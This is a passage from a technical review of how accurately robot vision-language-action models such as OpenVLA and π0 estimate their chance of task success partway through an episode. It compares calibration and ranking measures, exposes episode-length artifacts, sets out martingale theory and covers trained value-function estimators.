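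So a comparison at 50% progress matches an early step in the successes with a much later step in the failures. This could produce a confidence gap even if confidence had nothing to do with success. For example, if token confidence started at 95% and fell by one point every ten steps whatever the robot did, it would be 87.5% at the midpoint of a success that ended at step 150 and 80% at the midpoint of a failure that ran to step 300. The gap would be zero at the start and 7.5 points at the midpoint, entirely because of timing.

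A steady drift can't be the whole explanation, because it would make the gap widest at the end, and Zollo and Zemel found that the gap closed there. But their comparison doesn't rule out that episode length contributes. The running average is especially susceptible to this effect, because late in a failed episode it includes many steps from a stage that successful episodes never reach. This may be part of the reason its Brier score keeps improving.

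*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* borrows a remedy from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. At each step, it compares only the episodes still running, as a supervisor would. These have all lasted equally long, so length can't indicate which will succeed. The drawback is that the eventual successes still running at a late step are the slow ones, which may not be typical.

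Based on their curves, Zollo and Zemel suggest letting the robot carry out an opening stretch that is certain to be safe, then checking its confidence. This requires a way to tell where the middle of the episode is while it is still running. The average duration of earlier successes could serve as an estimate, but it would put the check at the right point only in an ordinary success. In a failure, the check would come too early by normalized progress.

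### How far the pattern extends

The six OpenVLA settings provide less evidence than six independent tests would, because the 8-bit model is a compressed copy of the full one and both face the same tasks. The experiment also leaves out LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks on which OpenVLA's confidence at the start was worst calibrated. A supervisor would benefit most from a good estimate partway through on long tasks.

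UniVLA is a different kind of model, but it hardly ever fails on these suites. It failed in only 14 episodes on the Spatial suite, too few to give a stable curve for their average confidence. Its ECE there at the start of the task is also mostly underconfidence, like NORA's on the Object suite, so most of any improvement would have to come from its confidence rising towards its 97% success rate. A supervisor could make the same correction at the start by consulting that rate. With UniVLA included, Zollo and Zemel conclude cautiously that estimates "may become more reliable after partial task progress".

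All of these models had further training on the LIBERO tasks before the test and output movements as tokens. Zollo and Zemel did not test unfamiliar tasks or models that output continuous movements, and their simulator leaves out sensor noise, delays and hardware faults.

Huang and colleagues, a separate group, provide a partial check by measuring raw token confidence on OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, before execution and at a 50% checkpoint. The last column again shows the score of a constant forecast.

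| LIBERO suite | Success rate | ECE at start | ECE at 50% | Brier score at start | Brier score at 50% | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 76.0% | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.176 | 0.182 |
| Object | 68.8% | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.240 | 0.224 | 0.215 |
| Goal | 88.2% | 0.291 | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.130 | 0.104 |

Both measures improved on all three suites, which supports the first half of Zollo and Zemel's curve. ECE fell by 87% on Spatial but by only 28% on Object. The comparison covers only two points in time, so it cannot locate a turning point or show whether the estimates get worse later. The 50% mark is also defined by normalized progress, so it has the same problem with episode length.

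The last column shows that even halfway through the task, raw token confidence had a better Brier score than a constant forecast only on the Spatial suite, and only slightly. On the other two suites, a supervisor would have had a better Brier score by always forecasting the robot's usual success rate.

Rescaling may account for much of the gain. Huang and colleagues rescaled a prompt ensemble to fit past outcomes, and its average ECE was already 0.036 at the start, close to its halfway value. By halfway, its Brier score had improved by only about 3%, and its ECE on the Object suite had risen from 0.023 to 0.043. Waiting until halfway therefore improves this kind of estimate very little once past records have corrected the overall level of confidence.

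Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found evidence against the running average as a general solution. They compared the current step's average token score with the running average of that score on tasks unseen by their trained estimators, including recordings from two physical robot arms. As in *SAFE*, they computed the AUROC from the most alarming value up to the length of the task's shortest episode.

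| Model and setting | Brier score, current step | Brier score, running average | AUROC, current step | AUROC, running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.364 | 0.356 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.282 | 0.257 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.532 | 0.544 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.294 | 0.361 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

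The running average had a better Brier score for OpenVLA, both in simulation and on the real arm, and a worse one for the other two models. For OpenVLA in simulation, the difference is far smaller than the variation between different choices of unseen tasks. The absolute Brier scores are not comparable with Zollo and Zemel's, because Francis-Meretzki and colleagues estimated the risk of failure as the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. This gives 0.105 for a probability of 90%, close to the expected 10%, but it can exceed 1 for low probabilities.

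The ranking results are harder to reconcile with Zollo and Zemel's finding that the running average tends to give failed episodes lower confidence. Only the running average for π0-FAST in simulation ranked episodes better than chance. The choice of suite may explain some of the discrepancy, since LIBERO-10 is harder than Spatial. The cut-off may explain more, because it removes the late part of failed episodes, when the running average has had the most time to fall.

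The WidowX recordings avoid the length problem because each lasts exactly 50 steps, even if the robot succeeds earlier. Of the 532 episodes, 244 succeeded and 288 failed. Even with the whole recording available, the running average ranked episodes no better than chance. Each method has only a single score, so the results do not show whether token confidence on a physical arm is any better at the midpoint than at the start. Huang and colleagues plotted calibration against progress over 151 runs on a real robot, but only for their own trained estimator.

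## Why would estimates be most reliable in the middle?

OpenVLA's token confidence matches its success rate best around the halfway point of an episode, then levels off or gets worse. Early estimates may be poor because the robot has seen little of the task. Late in a failing episode, the robot could be sure of its next movement even though it can no longer complete the task. The pattern may also come partly from how researchers line up short successes with long failures. A supervisor has good reason to wait for the middle of the task if the robot gains information as it works, but not if the peak comes only from the analysis.

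### Information builds up

Zollo and Zemel illustrate the value of gathering context with a robot that has to pick up a wine glass. It can hover above the stem to get a better look before deciding whether it is confident enough to continue.

New information, such as the observer's view of the cup robot's grasp, helps an estimator tell which episodes will fail. It can also lower ECE, because low confidence values that were scattered at random across episodes begin to occur mainly in those that fail.

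But ECE can also fall without any new information if the robot's confidence moves towards its usual success rate. This may explain much of the early improvement in raw token confidence, since Huang and colleagues' rescaled estimates had barely improved by the halfway point.

Better evidence that information builds up comes from *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, which compares only episodes still running at the same step. The researchers ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial with an extra mug as a distraction, and 51 of 500 episodes failed. At each planning step, they also computed the plan the robot would have made with a reworded instruction, a slightly altered camera image, or noise added to the network's activations. They used the disagreement between these plans as a warning signal, along with the difference between each new plan and the one before it.

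For the first seven planning steps, only the reworded instructions predicted failure better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The other signals became informative from about step 8. By about step 12, the activation noise and the changes between plans predicted failure better than the reworded instructions did, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79.

These signals therefore improved as the episode went on, and episode length can't explain the improvement. However, none of them is token confidence, and the late figures come from groups of only 85 to 175 episodes in which slow successes are over-represented. The improvement also comes late. A typical success on the standard version of the suite takes only 13 planning steps, so a warning at step 12 leaves little time to act.

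### Sure of the next movement

Once a cup has broken on the floor, the chance of success is zero, but token confidence may not fall because it concerns only the next movement. Zollo and Zemel suggest that this is why their curves get worse near the end. A robot may assign a high probability to a recovery movement, or to the movement that normally ends the task, even when neither can rescue the attempt.

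This problem has plenty of time to develop. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) finds that 64% to 66% of the steps in OpenVLA's failed episodes come after the failure has started. The paper counts a failure as starting at the last step at which the robot drops the object, or at the step by which a set share of successful episodes had reached a stage that the failed episode never reaches, whichever is earlier. If the robot never grasps the bowl, for example, the failure starts at the step by which that share of successful episodes had grasped it.

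A typical failure starts about a third of the way through the episode. Many failures were therefore probably already under way by the midpoint, where the confidence gap between successes and failures was widest. The robot's confidence may be reacting to trouble rather than predicting it. A supervisor could still use such a signal, since a robot that has fallen behind schedule can sometimes recover, but the signal would give less warning than a peak at the halfway point suggests.

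If a robot's confidence drops in response to trouble at the midpoint, it is less obvious why it should recover afterwards. The robot may be unsure just after a missed grasp, because the scene looks unlike its training demonstrations, and then become confident again as it settles into a repeated or idle motion that is easy to predict. Seligmann and colleagues saw such motions in real robots.

The gap could also close because confidence drops at the end of successful episodes. Two of Zollo and Zemel's recordings, in which a robot tries to put a wine bottle on a rack, fit this explanation better. In the failed episode, the robot knocked the bottle over and its confidence stayed low for the rest of the attempt. In the successful one, its confidence at 98% progress was so low that it would have triggered an alarm at other points in the task. Two recordings are too few to show whether this pattern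 is typical.

### The time limit

Only failed LIBERO episodes run to the time limit. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reveals about the outcome, using 1,562 episodes recorded with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. All 262 failures ended at the 220-step limit. On the perturbed tasks of LIBERO-plus, the median successful episode took 97 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and 112 for π0.5.

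A score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all 18 validation splits and in three further tests on unseen tasks. A monitor that counts the time since the robot's hand last moved by more than a centimetre had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole episodes, but only 0.637 when each task was limited to an early window, as in *SAFE*. The monitor's output does contain some information about failure, but most of its apparent accuracy came from episode length.

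*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* found the same effect in 500 standard LIBERO-Spatial episodes. The table compares each warning signal's AUROC over the whole episode with its AUROC over the first five planning steps, which every episode reaches.

| Warning signal | Whole episode | First five planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Altered camera images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
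| Noise in the network's activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Changes from one plan to the next | 1.000 | 0.629 |

The whole-episode scores are high because they use each signal's largest value, and a longer episode has more chances to reach a large one. The right-hand column is less conclusive because only 14 of these episodes failed, so the test could have missed a modest early signal.

Neither experiment examined the curve of token confidence against progress, so applying their result to that curve is an inference. Zollo and Zemel compared one value per episode at the same percentage of progress, not the largest value over each episode. They therefore compared successes and failures at very different steps.

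This alone can produce a peak in the middle. Suppose a robot's confidence depends only on how many steps have passed. It is 85% between steps 100 and 180 and 95% at all other steps. Successes take 97 steps and failures take 220.

| Progress | Step in a success | Step in a failure | Confidence in a success | Confidence in a failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 | 55 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
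| 50% | 49 | 110 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 73 | 165 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 99% | 96 | 218 | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The gap opens by the midpoint and closes at the end, as in Zollo and Zemel's plots. But a supervisor watching a success and a failure side by side would see the same confidence in each while both were running.

Real token confidence depends on what the camera sees, so this example can't fully explain the peak. But it shows that the shape of the curve alone doesn't prove that the robot's estimates are informative halfway through. Plotting the same recordings against elapsed steps would show how much of the peak remains.

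### What an ideal forecaster would do

Probability theory provides a standard for judging these curves. Let H_t be everything the forecaster has observed up to step t. The ideal forecaster reports the true chance of success (Y = 1) given that history:

F_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t)

This forecaster is calibrated at every step, because whenever it reports 80% the true chance of success is 80%.

Its forecasts also form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value:

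E[F_{t+1} | H_t] = F_t

This holds because the forecaster keeps its full history, so H_{t+1} contains everything in H_t. If H_t were enough to predict that the forecast would likely be higher at the next step, it would also be enough to raise the forecast now.

It follows that the expected Brier score can never rise. Because the forecaster is calibrated, only the informativeness part of the score is left:

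S_t = E[F_t(1 − F_t)] = E[F_t] − E[F_t²]

The average forecast E[F_t] is the same at every step, namely the overall success rate. For a martingale, the average squared forecast grows by exactly the average squared change:

E[F_{t+1}²] = E[F_t²] + E[(F_{t+1} − F_t)²]

Subtracting one step's score from the next gives

S_t − S_{t+1} = E[(F_{t+1} − F_t)²]

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The Brier score falls whenever the forecaster learns something that changes its forecast, and otherwise stays the same.

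For the cup robot, the ideal forecast moves from 70% to 90% after a good grasp and to 10% after a bad one. The average squared change is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12, which equals the drop in the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.09. At the end the forecaster knows the outcome, so its score is zero.

By contrast, a proxy that behaves like token confidence starts at 90%. Midway, it drops to 50% after a bad grasp and stays at 90% after a good one. After a bad grasp, it then climbs back to 90% and stays there, even if the cup is on the floor.

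| Forecaster | Measure | Start | After the grasp | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Ideal | ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy | Brier score | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Proxy | ECE | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both of the proxy's measures are best in the middle of the task, as OpenVLA's are. At the end, the proxy's Brier score is worse than the 0.21 that a constant 70% forecast would get, even though anyone watching could see the outcome by then.

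Forgetting can also make a forecaster's Brier score rise late in the task. Suppose the forecaster sees the grasp and reports 90% or 10%, but later forgets the grasp and returns to 70%. Its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.21, but its ECE stays at zero because 70% of all episodes succeed. Forgetting therefore can't fully explain Zollo and Zemel's results, which also include a late increase in calibration error. Either the proxy must have drifted away from the success rate, or the measurement method must have produced the increase.

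### How measurement can mislead

An ideal forecaster's Brier score is guaranteed never to rise when researchers compare all episodes after the same number of steps and count each finished episode at its known outcome. Comparing episodes by normalized progress breaks this condition, because nobody watching an episode knows how long it will last.

If 70% of episodes succeed at step 100 and the rest fail at step 220, a forecaster that sees only a clock does best by reporting 70% up to step 100 and 0% for any episode still running after that. Measured against elapsed steps, it is perfectly calibrated throughout, and its Brier score drops from 0.21 to zero at step 100.

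The same forecaster looks quite different when measured against normalized progress. Up to about 45% progress, it reports 70% for every episode. After that point, the failures have passed step 100, so it reports 0% for them but still reports 70% for the successes. Its Brier score suddenly improves from 0.21 to 0.063, while its ECE jumps from zero to 0.21 because every episode still given 70% succeeds. Both changes happen only because the failures run longer than 100 steps, but an analyst would conclude that the forecaster had become good at spotting failures and badly calibrated just before the midpoint.

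Comparing only the episodes that are still running avoids this problem, but even an ideal forecaster's Brier score can then rise. On LIBERO-plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes, and half of the successes were over by step 97. A forecaster that used only the elapsed time should report an 86% chance of success at the start and about 76% for an episode still running at step 97. Its Brier score on the running episodes would rise from 0.12 to 0.18 because many of the successes have already finished. The score at each step should therefore be compared with that of a constant forecast for the episodes still running at that step, not with the score at the start.

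### Forecasts that move too much

Economists have used the martingale property to test whether people update their beliefs sensibly. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines the movement of a series of forecasts as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a forecast F as F(1 − F). For a calibrated forecast, this uncertainty is the informativeness part of the Brier score. For an ideal forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

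In their example, someone forecasts whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, as the theory requires.

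Real forecasts don't always move by the same amount as their uncertainty falls. Augenblick and Rabin looked at over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the drop in uncertainty justified. Prices on a sports betting market came close to matching the drop once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The closest case to a robot is an algorithm that estimates the home team's chance of winning as a baseball game goes on. Its uncertainty fell slightly more than its estimates moved, so even a well-designed estimator can show a mismatch.

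The same test would suit a robot's success estimates. The test adds up the changes within each episode, so it doesn't need to align short episodes with long ones. If the known outcome counts as the final estimate, the total movement in an episode should, on average, equal the uncertainty at the start.

The stuck proxy fails the test badly. It starts at 90%, so its initial uncertainty is 0.09. Its movement averages 0.33 per episode, with 0.08 from the dip to 50% and back after a bad grasp and 0.25 from the final jump from 90% to the actual outcome. That is more than three times the movement expected of an ideal forecaster starting at 90%. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about ten of the proxy's episodes.

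The test can mislead before the outcome is known. A proxy that stays at 90% throughout has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so it passes until the final jump to the outcome. A constant 70% forecast passes even then, because the movement in that jump averages 0.21, exactly its initial uncertainty. The test can therefore catch a robot whose confidence swings without good reason, but checking whether the confidence separates good grasps from bad ones still requires the Brier score or the AUROC.

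## Can an estimator be trained to keep improving until the end?

Token confidence becomes less accurate late in an episode, whereas an ideal forecaster's Brier score never gets worse. To get closer to that ideal, researchers train a separate estimator on recorded episodes with known outcomes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train theirs on how the chance of success changes from one step to the next. Huang and colleagues first learn what successful episodes look like at each stage, then convert a new episode's similarity to them into a probability of success.

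### The value function as a target

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define a sequential Brier score, which grades an estimator separately at each step t:

BS(t) = E[(f(h_t) − Y)²]

Here h_t is everything recorded up to step t, f(h_t) is the estimate, and Y is the final outcome.

Their main theorem identifies the estimator with the lowest possible score. In reinforcement learning, which trains robots through rewards, a value function gives the total reward a policy can expect from a given point onwards. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing the task and nothing otherwise, and its chance of success is 70%, its expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. With this reward, the value function equals the robot's chance of success, which is the ideal estimate.

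The theorem holds because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator scores best on average by reporting the true chance of success. In practice, this means researchers can also produce success estimates with the methods for learning value functions that have been developed over decades in reinforcement learning.

Those methods need recordings labelled with outcomes. In the two-step task where only the first movement matters, the robot's 50% confidence in its second movement matches how often the demonstrators chose that movement, so even a full set of expert labels for its movements would leave its confidence unrelated to success. An estimator trained on outcomes would learn that the task succeeds with either second movement, and would report 100% at both steps.

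### Learning each step from the next

The simplest way to learn from outcomes is Monte Carlo training, which labels every step with the episode's final outcome, as *SAFE* does. With few recordings, one unlucky ending can distort the estimate for every step before it.

Temporal-difference training uses the outcome only at the last step. At every earlier step, it pulls the estimate towards the estimate one step later. The two penalties are:

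- before the last step: (f(h_t) − f(h_{t+1}))²
- at the last step: (f(h_T) − Y)²

Suppose the recordings contain 100 good grasps, 90 of which led to success. One of the ten failures is the only episode in which the cup started at the edge of the table. Monte Carlo training labels the opening image of that episode a failure, so the network may learn to predict failure whenever the cup starts at the edge. Temporal-difference training instead pulls the opening estimate towards the estimate just after the grasp, which is about 90% because it draws on all 100 good grasps. The estimate for a cup at the edge therefore also ends up near 90%.

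The method can also spread mistakes. If the robot gets a weaker grip on a cup at the edge and the network can't distinguish this grip from a firmer one, the 90% is wrong and the error passes back to the start of the episode. Monte Carlo training would correct it once the recordings contained enough cups at the edge.

A forecast that never changes satisfies the first penalty perfectly. Only the last step compares the estimate with the actual outcome, and the outcome affects earlier estimates only by passing back through the episode one step at a time. The network is also trained to match its own predictions, which can make training unstable. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore take the next-step estimates from an older copy of the network, which they update only periodically.

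Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, prove that fitting the last estimate to the outcome, and then each earlier estimate to the one after it, gives the true probability of success given the history so far at every step, if data are unlimited. Monte Carlo training has the same target, so the choice between the two methods matters only because data are limited.

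### Results on unseen tasks

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on four VLAs, using LIBERO-10 and the real-robot recordings from *SAFE*. They trained each estimator on some tasks, tested it on two or three others, and repeated this with 21 random choices of tasks. Some estimators used SAFE-LSTM's network, which took the VLA's internal features as input, and the others used a similar network that took only token probabilities.

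The table gives Brier scores on unseen tasks, where lower is better. The constant forecast is always the VLA's overall success rate in that setting.

| Model and setting | Constant forecast | Features, Monte Carlo | Features, temporal difference | Token probabilities, Monte Carlo | Token probabilities, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
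| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.09 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.24 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.15 | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

Temporal-difference training had the lower score in ten of the eleven comparisons. It also beat the constant forecast everywhere except on UniVLA, which succeeds in about 91% of episodes and so leaves little room to improve on that forecast.

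Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the advantage of temporal-difference training. The researchers kept the settings that gave SAFE's original detectors the best AUROC, but chose the settings for their own method by Brier score. *SAFE* also gives extra weight to the rarer outcome, which distorts its probabilities when the robot rarely fails and could explain part of the gap for UniVLA and π0. This weighting matters much less for the two real robots, which failed in about half of their recorded episodes, and temporal-difference training still had clearly lower Brier scores on them.

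The gains in AUROC were less consistent.

| Model and setting | Features, Monte Carlo | Features, temporal difference | Token probabilities, Monte Carlo | Token probabilities, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.65 | 0.83 | – | – |
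| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

With internal features as input, ranking got slightly worse on three of the four LIBERO settings. The drops of about four points for OpenVLA and UniVLA are smaller than the standard deviation across choices of unseen tasks, which was 5 to 13 points. But they show that much of the Brier score improvement for these two models came from better calibration, rather than better separation of failures from successes.

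Temporal-difference training helped even less in a network without memory. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained SAFE-MLP's network, which sees one step at a time, with a standard Monte Carlo objective, and it ranked unseen episodes better than the temporal-difference version in all six settings. This is possibly because a good grip and a poor one can look alike in a single step, so training on the next step's estimate mixes histories that the final outcome would distinguish. On the WidowX arm, SAFE-MLP's original running total, which is not a probability, ranked episodes best of all (0.83).

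Temporal-difference training also needs failed episodes, though not many. In a LIBERO-10 experiment, when researchers kept only 30% of the failed episodes for training, the Brier score on unseen tasks barely changed (from 0.097 to 0.100) and AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.77. When they kept 10%, the Brier score was 0.135 and AUROC was 0.59.

### From the first step to the last

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also plotted the Brier score against normalized progress. Early in the episode, temporal-difference and Monte Carlo training gave similar results. Scores then improved for all the trained methods. Most of the temporal-difference estimators kept increasing their lead over the constant forecast as the episode advanced, while several Monte Carlo estimators hardly improved on it. By contrast, Zollo and Zemel found that the current step's token confidence was at its best around the middle.

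In one recorded episode, OpenVLA had to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce into a basket. The estimated chance of failure rose at around step 140, when the robot got stuck while trying to drop the soup. It fell after the robot recovered at around step 275, and rose again at step 336 as the robot reached for the second can. The robot completed the task. Monte Carlo estimates changed more smoothly on this episode and reacted less to the difficulties.

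Some of the late improvement in simulation may come from tracking elapsed time, since only failed episodes run to the time limit and a network with memory can learn to recognize a long episode. A supervisor can legitimately use this information, but comparing episodes at equal progress makes it look more useful than it is.

The real-robot recordings avoid this problem because the Franka and WidowX episodes have a fixed length for each task. The trained estimators' errors also fell over time on these recordings, which is the best evidence that an estimator can keep improving its forecast as the robot works. The evidence is still limited, since it covers two robots doing pick-and-place tasks. On unseen Franka tasks, the best Brier score was 0.215, not far below the 0.25 of a constant forecast.

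Unmodified VLAs can also contain information about the outcome beyond elapsed time. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trained simple readouts on the internal features of several models and compared episodes of the same task at the same step. The features still indicated which episodes would succeed. The researchers do not claim that the features contain a "Bellman-consistent" value function, one whose estimate at each step agrees with its estimates at the next, the property that temporal-difference training tries to create.

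Wu and colleagues trained a much larger estimator, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, in a similar way. It receives the task description and recent camera images. In one failed episode, its estimate rose as the robot grasped and lifted a bowl, fell when the placement became unstable, and stayed low after the bowl tipped over. Robometer, a model that learns to estimate progress mainly from demonstrations, continued to give high scores.

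At the end of LIBERO episodes, the large estimator's mean squared error was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for a version of Robometer with extra training on the benchmark and 0.21 for the original. An ideal forecaster would score zero there, because the outcome is visible. These figures don't measure accuracy in the middle of the episode. The training gives failed episodes soft final labels instead of 0, which may help the robot learn from partly successful attempts but makes the output harder to read as a probability.

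### Familiarity with success

Huang and colleagues' method, VLAConf, needs far fewer labelled failures because it learns mainly from successful demonstrations. It first uses a Coin-Flip Network to measure how familiar the current situation is. Each recorded step in the demonstrations gets a random list of 64 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict that list from the VLA's internal features.

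The lists are random, so the network's best prediction for similar situations is the average of their lists. If a situation occurs once, the network can memorize its list, and the average squared value of its predictions is 1. If a situation occurs 100 times, the plus and minus ones nearly cancel, and the average squared value is about 1/100. A large output therefore means that successful robots have rarely been in this situation.

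The network also receives the step number, because the same situation can be normal at one stage and a bad sign at another. For example, an open gripper is expected before a grasp but not while the robot should be carrying the cup. VLAConf then takes either the average or the maximum of the scores so far and converts it into a probability with Platt scaling.

Only the two scaling constants depend on recorded failures. For the tests on π0.5, Huang and colleagues fitted them on 50 of each suite's 500 episodes. Since π0.5 failed in fewer than one in ten episodes, those 50 would contain only about four or five failures.

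The method assumes that a robot is more likely to succeed in a familiar situation, so it can miss failures that look normal, just as *VLA-FAIL*'s feature distance can.

### Why a better Brier score came with a worse ECE

Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf on OpenVLA-OFT before execution and at 50% progress. Averaged over three LIBERO suites, its Brier score improved from 0.161 to 0.107, but its ECE worsened from 0.034 to 0.119.

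| LIBERO suite | Success rate | ECE at start | ECE at 50% | Brier score at start | Brier score at 50% | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 74.6% | 0.033 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.120 | 0.189 |
| Object | 69.8% | 0.035 | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.195 | 0.211 |
| Goal | 90.2% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.089 | 0.007 | 0.088 |

At the start, the Brier scores almost matched those of a constant forecast, so the estimates must have been close to the average success rate in nearly every episode. This explains the low ECE. By halfway, the estimates had spread out and separated many failures from successes, but they didn't match the actual success rates.

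On the Spatial suite, the estimates became better at separating successes from failures, which the ECE does not measure. The ECE of 0.213 is an average gap, and the average of the squared gaps is at least the square of that, so the calibration part of the Brier score was at least 0.213², or about 0.045. That leaves at most 0.075 for the informativeness part, down from about 0.19 at the start. An alarm threshold could use this separation immediately, but the probabilities would need rescaling.

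Most of the gain seems to come from the step number. Without it, the Brier score at 50% progress was 0.166, hardly better than before execution (0.169). Huang and colleagues conclude that a situation has to be judged relative to its stage in the task.

But the step number may also reveal the outcome. Halfway through an episode that runs to the time limit, the robot may already have been working for longer than most successful demonstrations last, so the situation would look unfamiliar whatever the robot was doing. This could help explain the Goal suite, where the estimator predicted nearly every outcome at the midpoint (Brier score 0.007). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are "retrospective", because they measured progress in successful episodes against the moment of success, which nobody knows in advance.

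The improvement was smaller on π0.5. The average Brier score fell from 0.082 before execution to 0.067 at the midpoint, and most of that change came from the Goal suite (0.091 to 0.053). On the Spatial suite, it fell only from 0.072 to 0.071.

Familiarity can also be a poor guide to success even when calibration error is low. On one set of perturbed tasks from LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes, and VLAConf's ECE and Brier score at the midpoint were both 0.034. An estimator that always forecast certain success would get exactly these scores. VLAConf's negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.94, worse than the roughly 0.15 for a constant forecast of 96.6%.

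### VLAConf over time and on a real robot

Huang and colleagues also plotted the three error measures throughout the episode, for both VLAs and both ways of combining scores. Some curves improved substantially once the robot had made visible progress, while others stayed flat or got worse near the end. VLAConf therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate at every later step, and its training doesn't encourage one. The familiarity network is trained without outcome data, and two scaling parameters cannot correct a score whose meaning changes during the episode.

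The researchers ran 151 episodes of three tasks on a physical Franka arm. The last column gives the Brier score of always forecasting that task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

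VLAConf did slightly worse than the constant forecast on all three tasks. The comparison favours the constant forecast, which uses a success rate known only after the test, and about 50 episodes per task is a small sample. Even so, the results give no sign that VLAConf's probabilities were more useful than the robot's usual success rate. VLAConf's error stayed fairly stable over time on the cup task and was larger on the two harder tasks, where a useful estimate would matter most.

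### Value functions built to train robots

Many robots already have a value function, because developers use one to improve the policy. In *π∗0.6* (2025), for example, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. A separate network estimated how well each attempt was going so that the robot could learn which of its actions had helped.

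This network predicts the number of steps remaining until success, not the chance of success. The prediction is a negative number scaled to lie between −1 and 0, and failed episodes get a large penalty. If failure counts as −1, a value of −0.6 could describe a robot that is certain to succeed but slow, or one that is equally likely to finish soon (−0.2) or fail. A supervisor would leave the first robot alone but might help the second.

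The network predicts a distribution over 201 possible values, so the probability it assigns to the failure end could in principle serve as a success estimate, but Amin and colleagues use only the average. They show example curves in which the value drops when the robot makes a mistake, and they evaluate their training method by the robot's success rate and speed. Neither tests whether the values are calibrated.

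The training data may also make such a value function less reliable for deciding when a human should take over. They include demonstrations by people, the robot's own attempts, and attempts in which an expert stepped in to correct the robot. If many of the recorded successes depended on an expert's correction, a network trained on them would tend to overestimate the robot's chance of success when it continues alone.

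Tests of these value functions have mostly measured ranking. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) evaluated a value function of the same kind, which separated successful episodes from failed ones perfectly, with a score of 1.000. A new method that learns from the moments when a robot retries a movement matched that score and was much better at registering small mistakes. A value function can therefore judge whole episodes perfectly and still miss the moment something goes wrong.

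*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) checks how models that predict the consequences of actions rate sequences known to fail. It counts a value above 0.5 as optimistic but does not assume that the value is a calibrated success probability.

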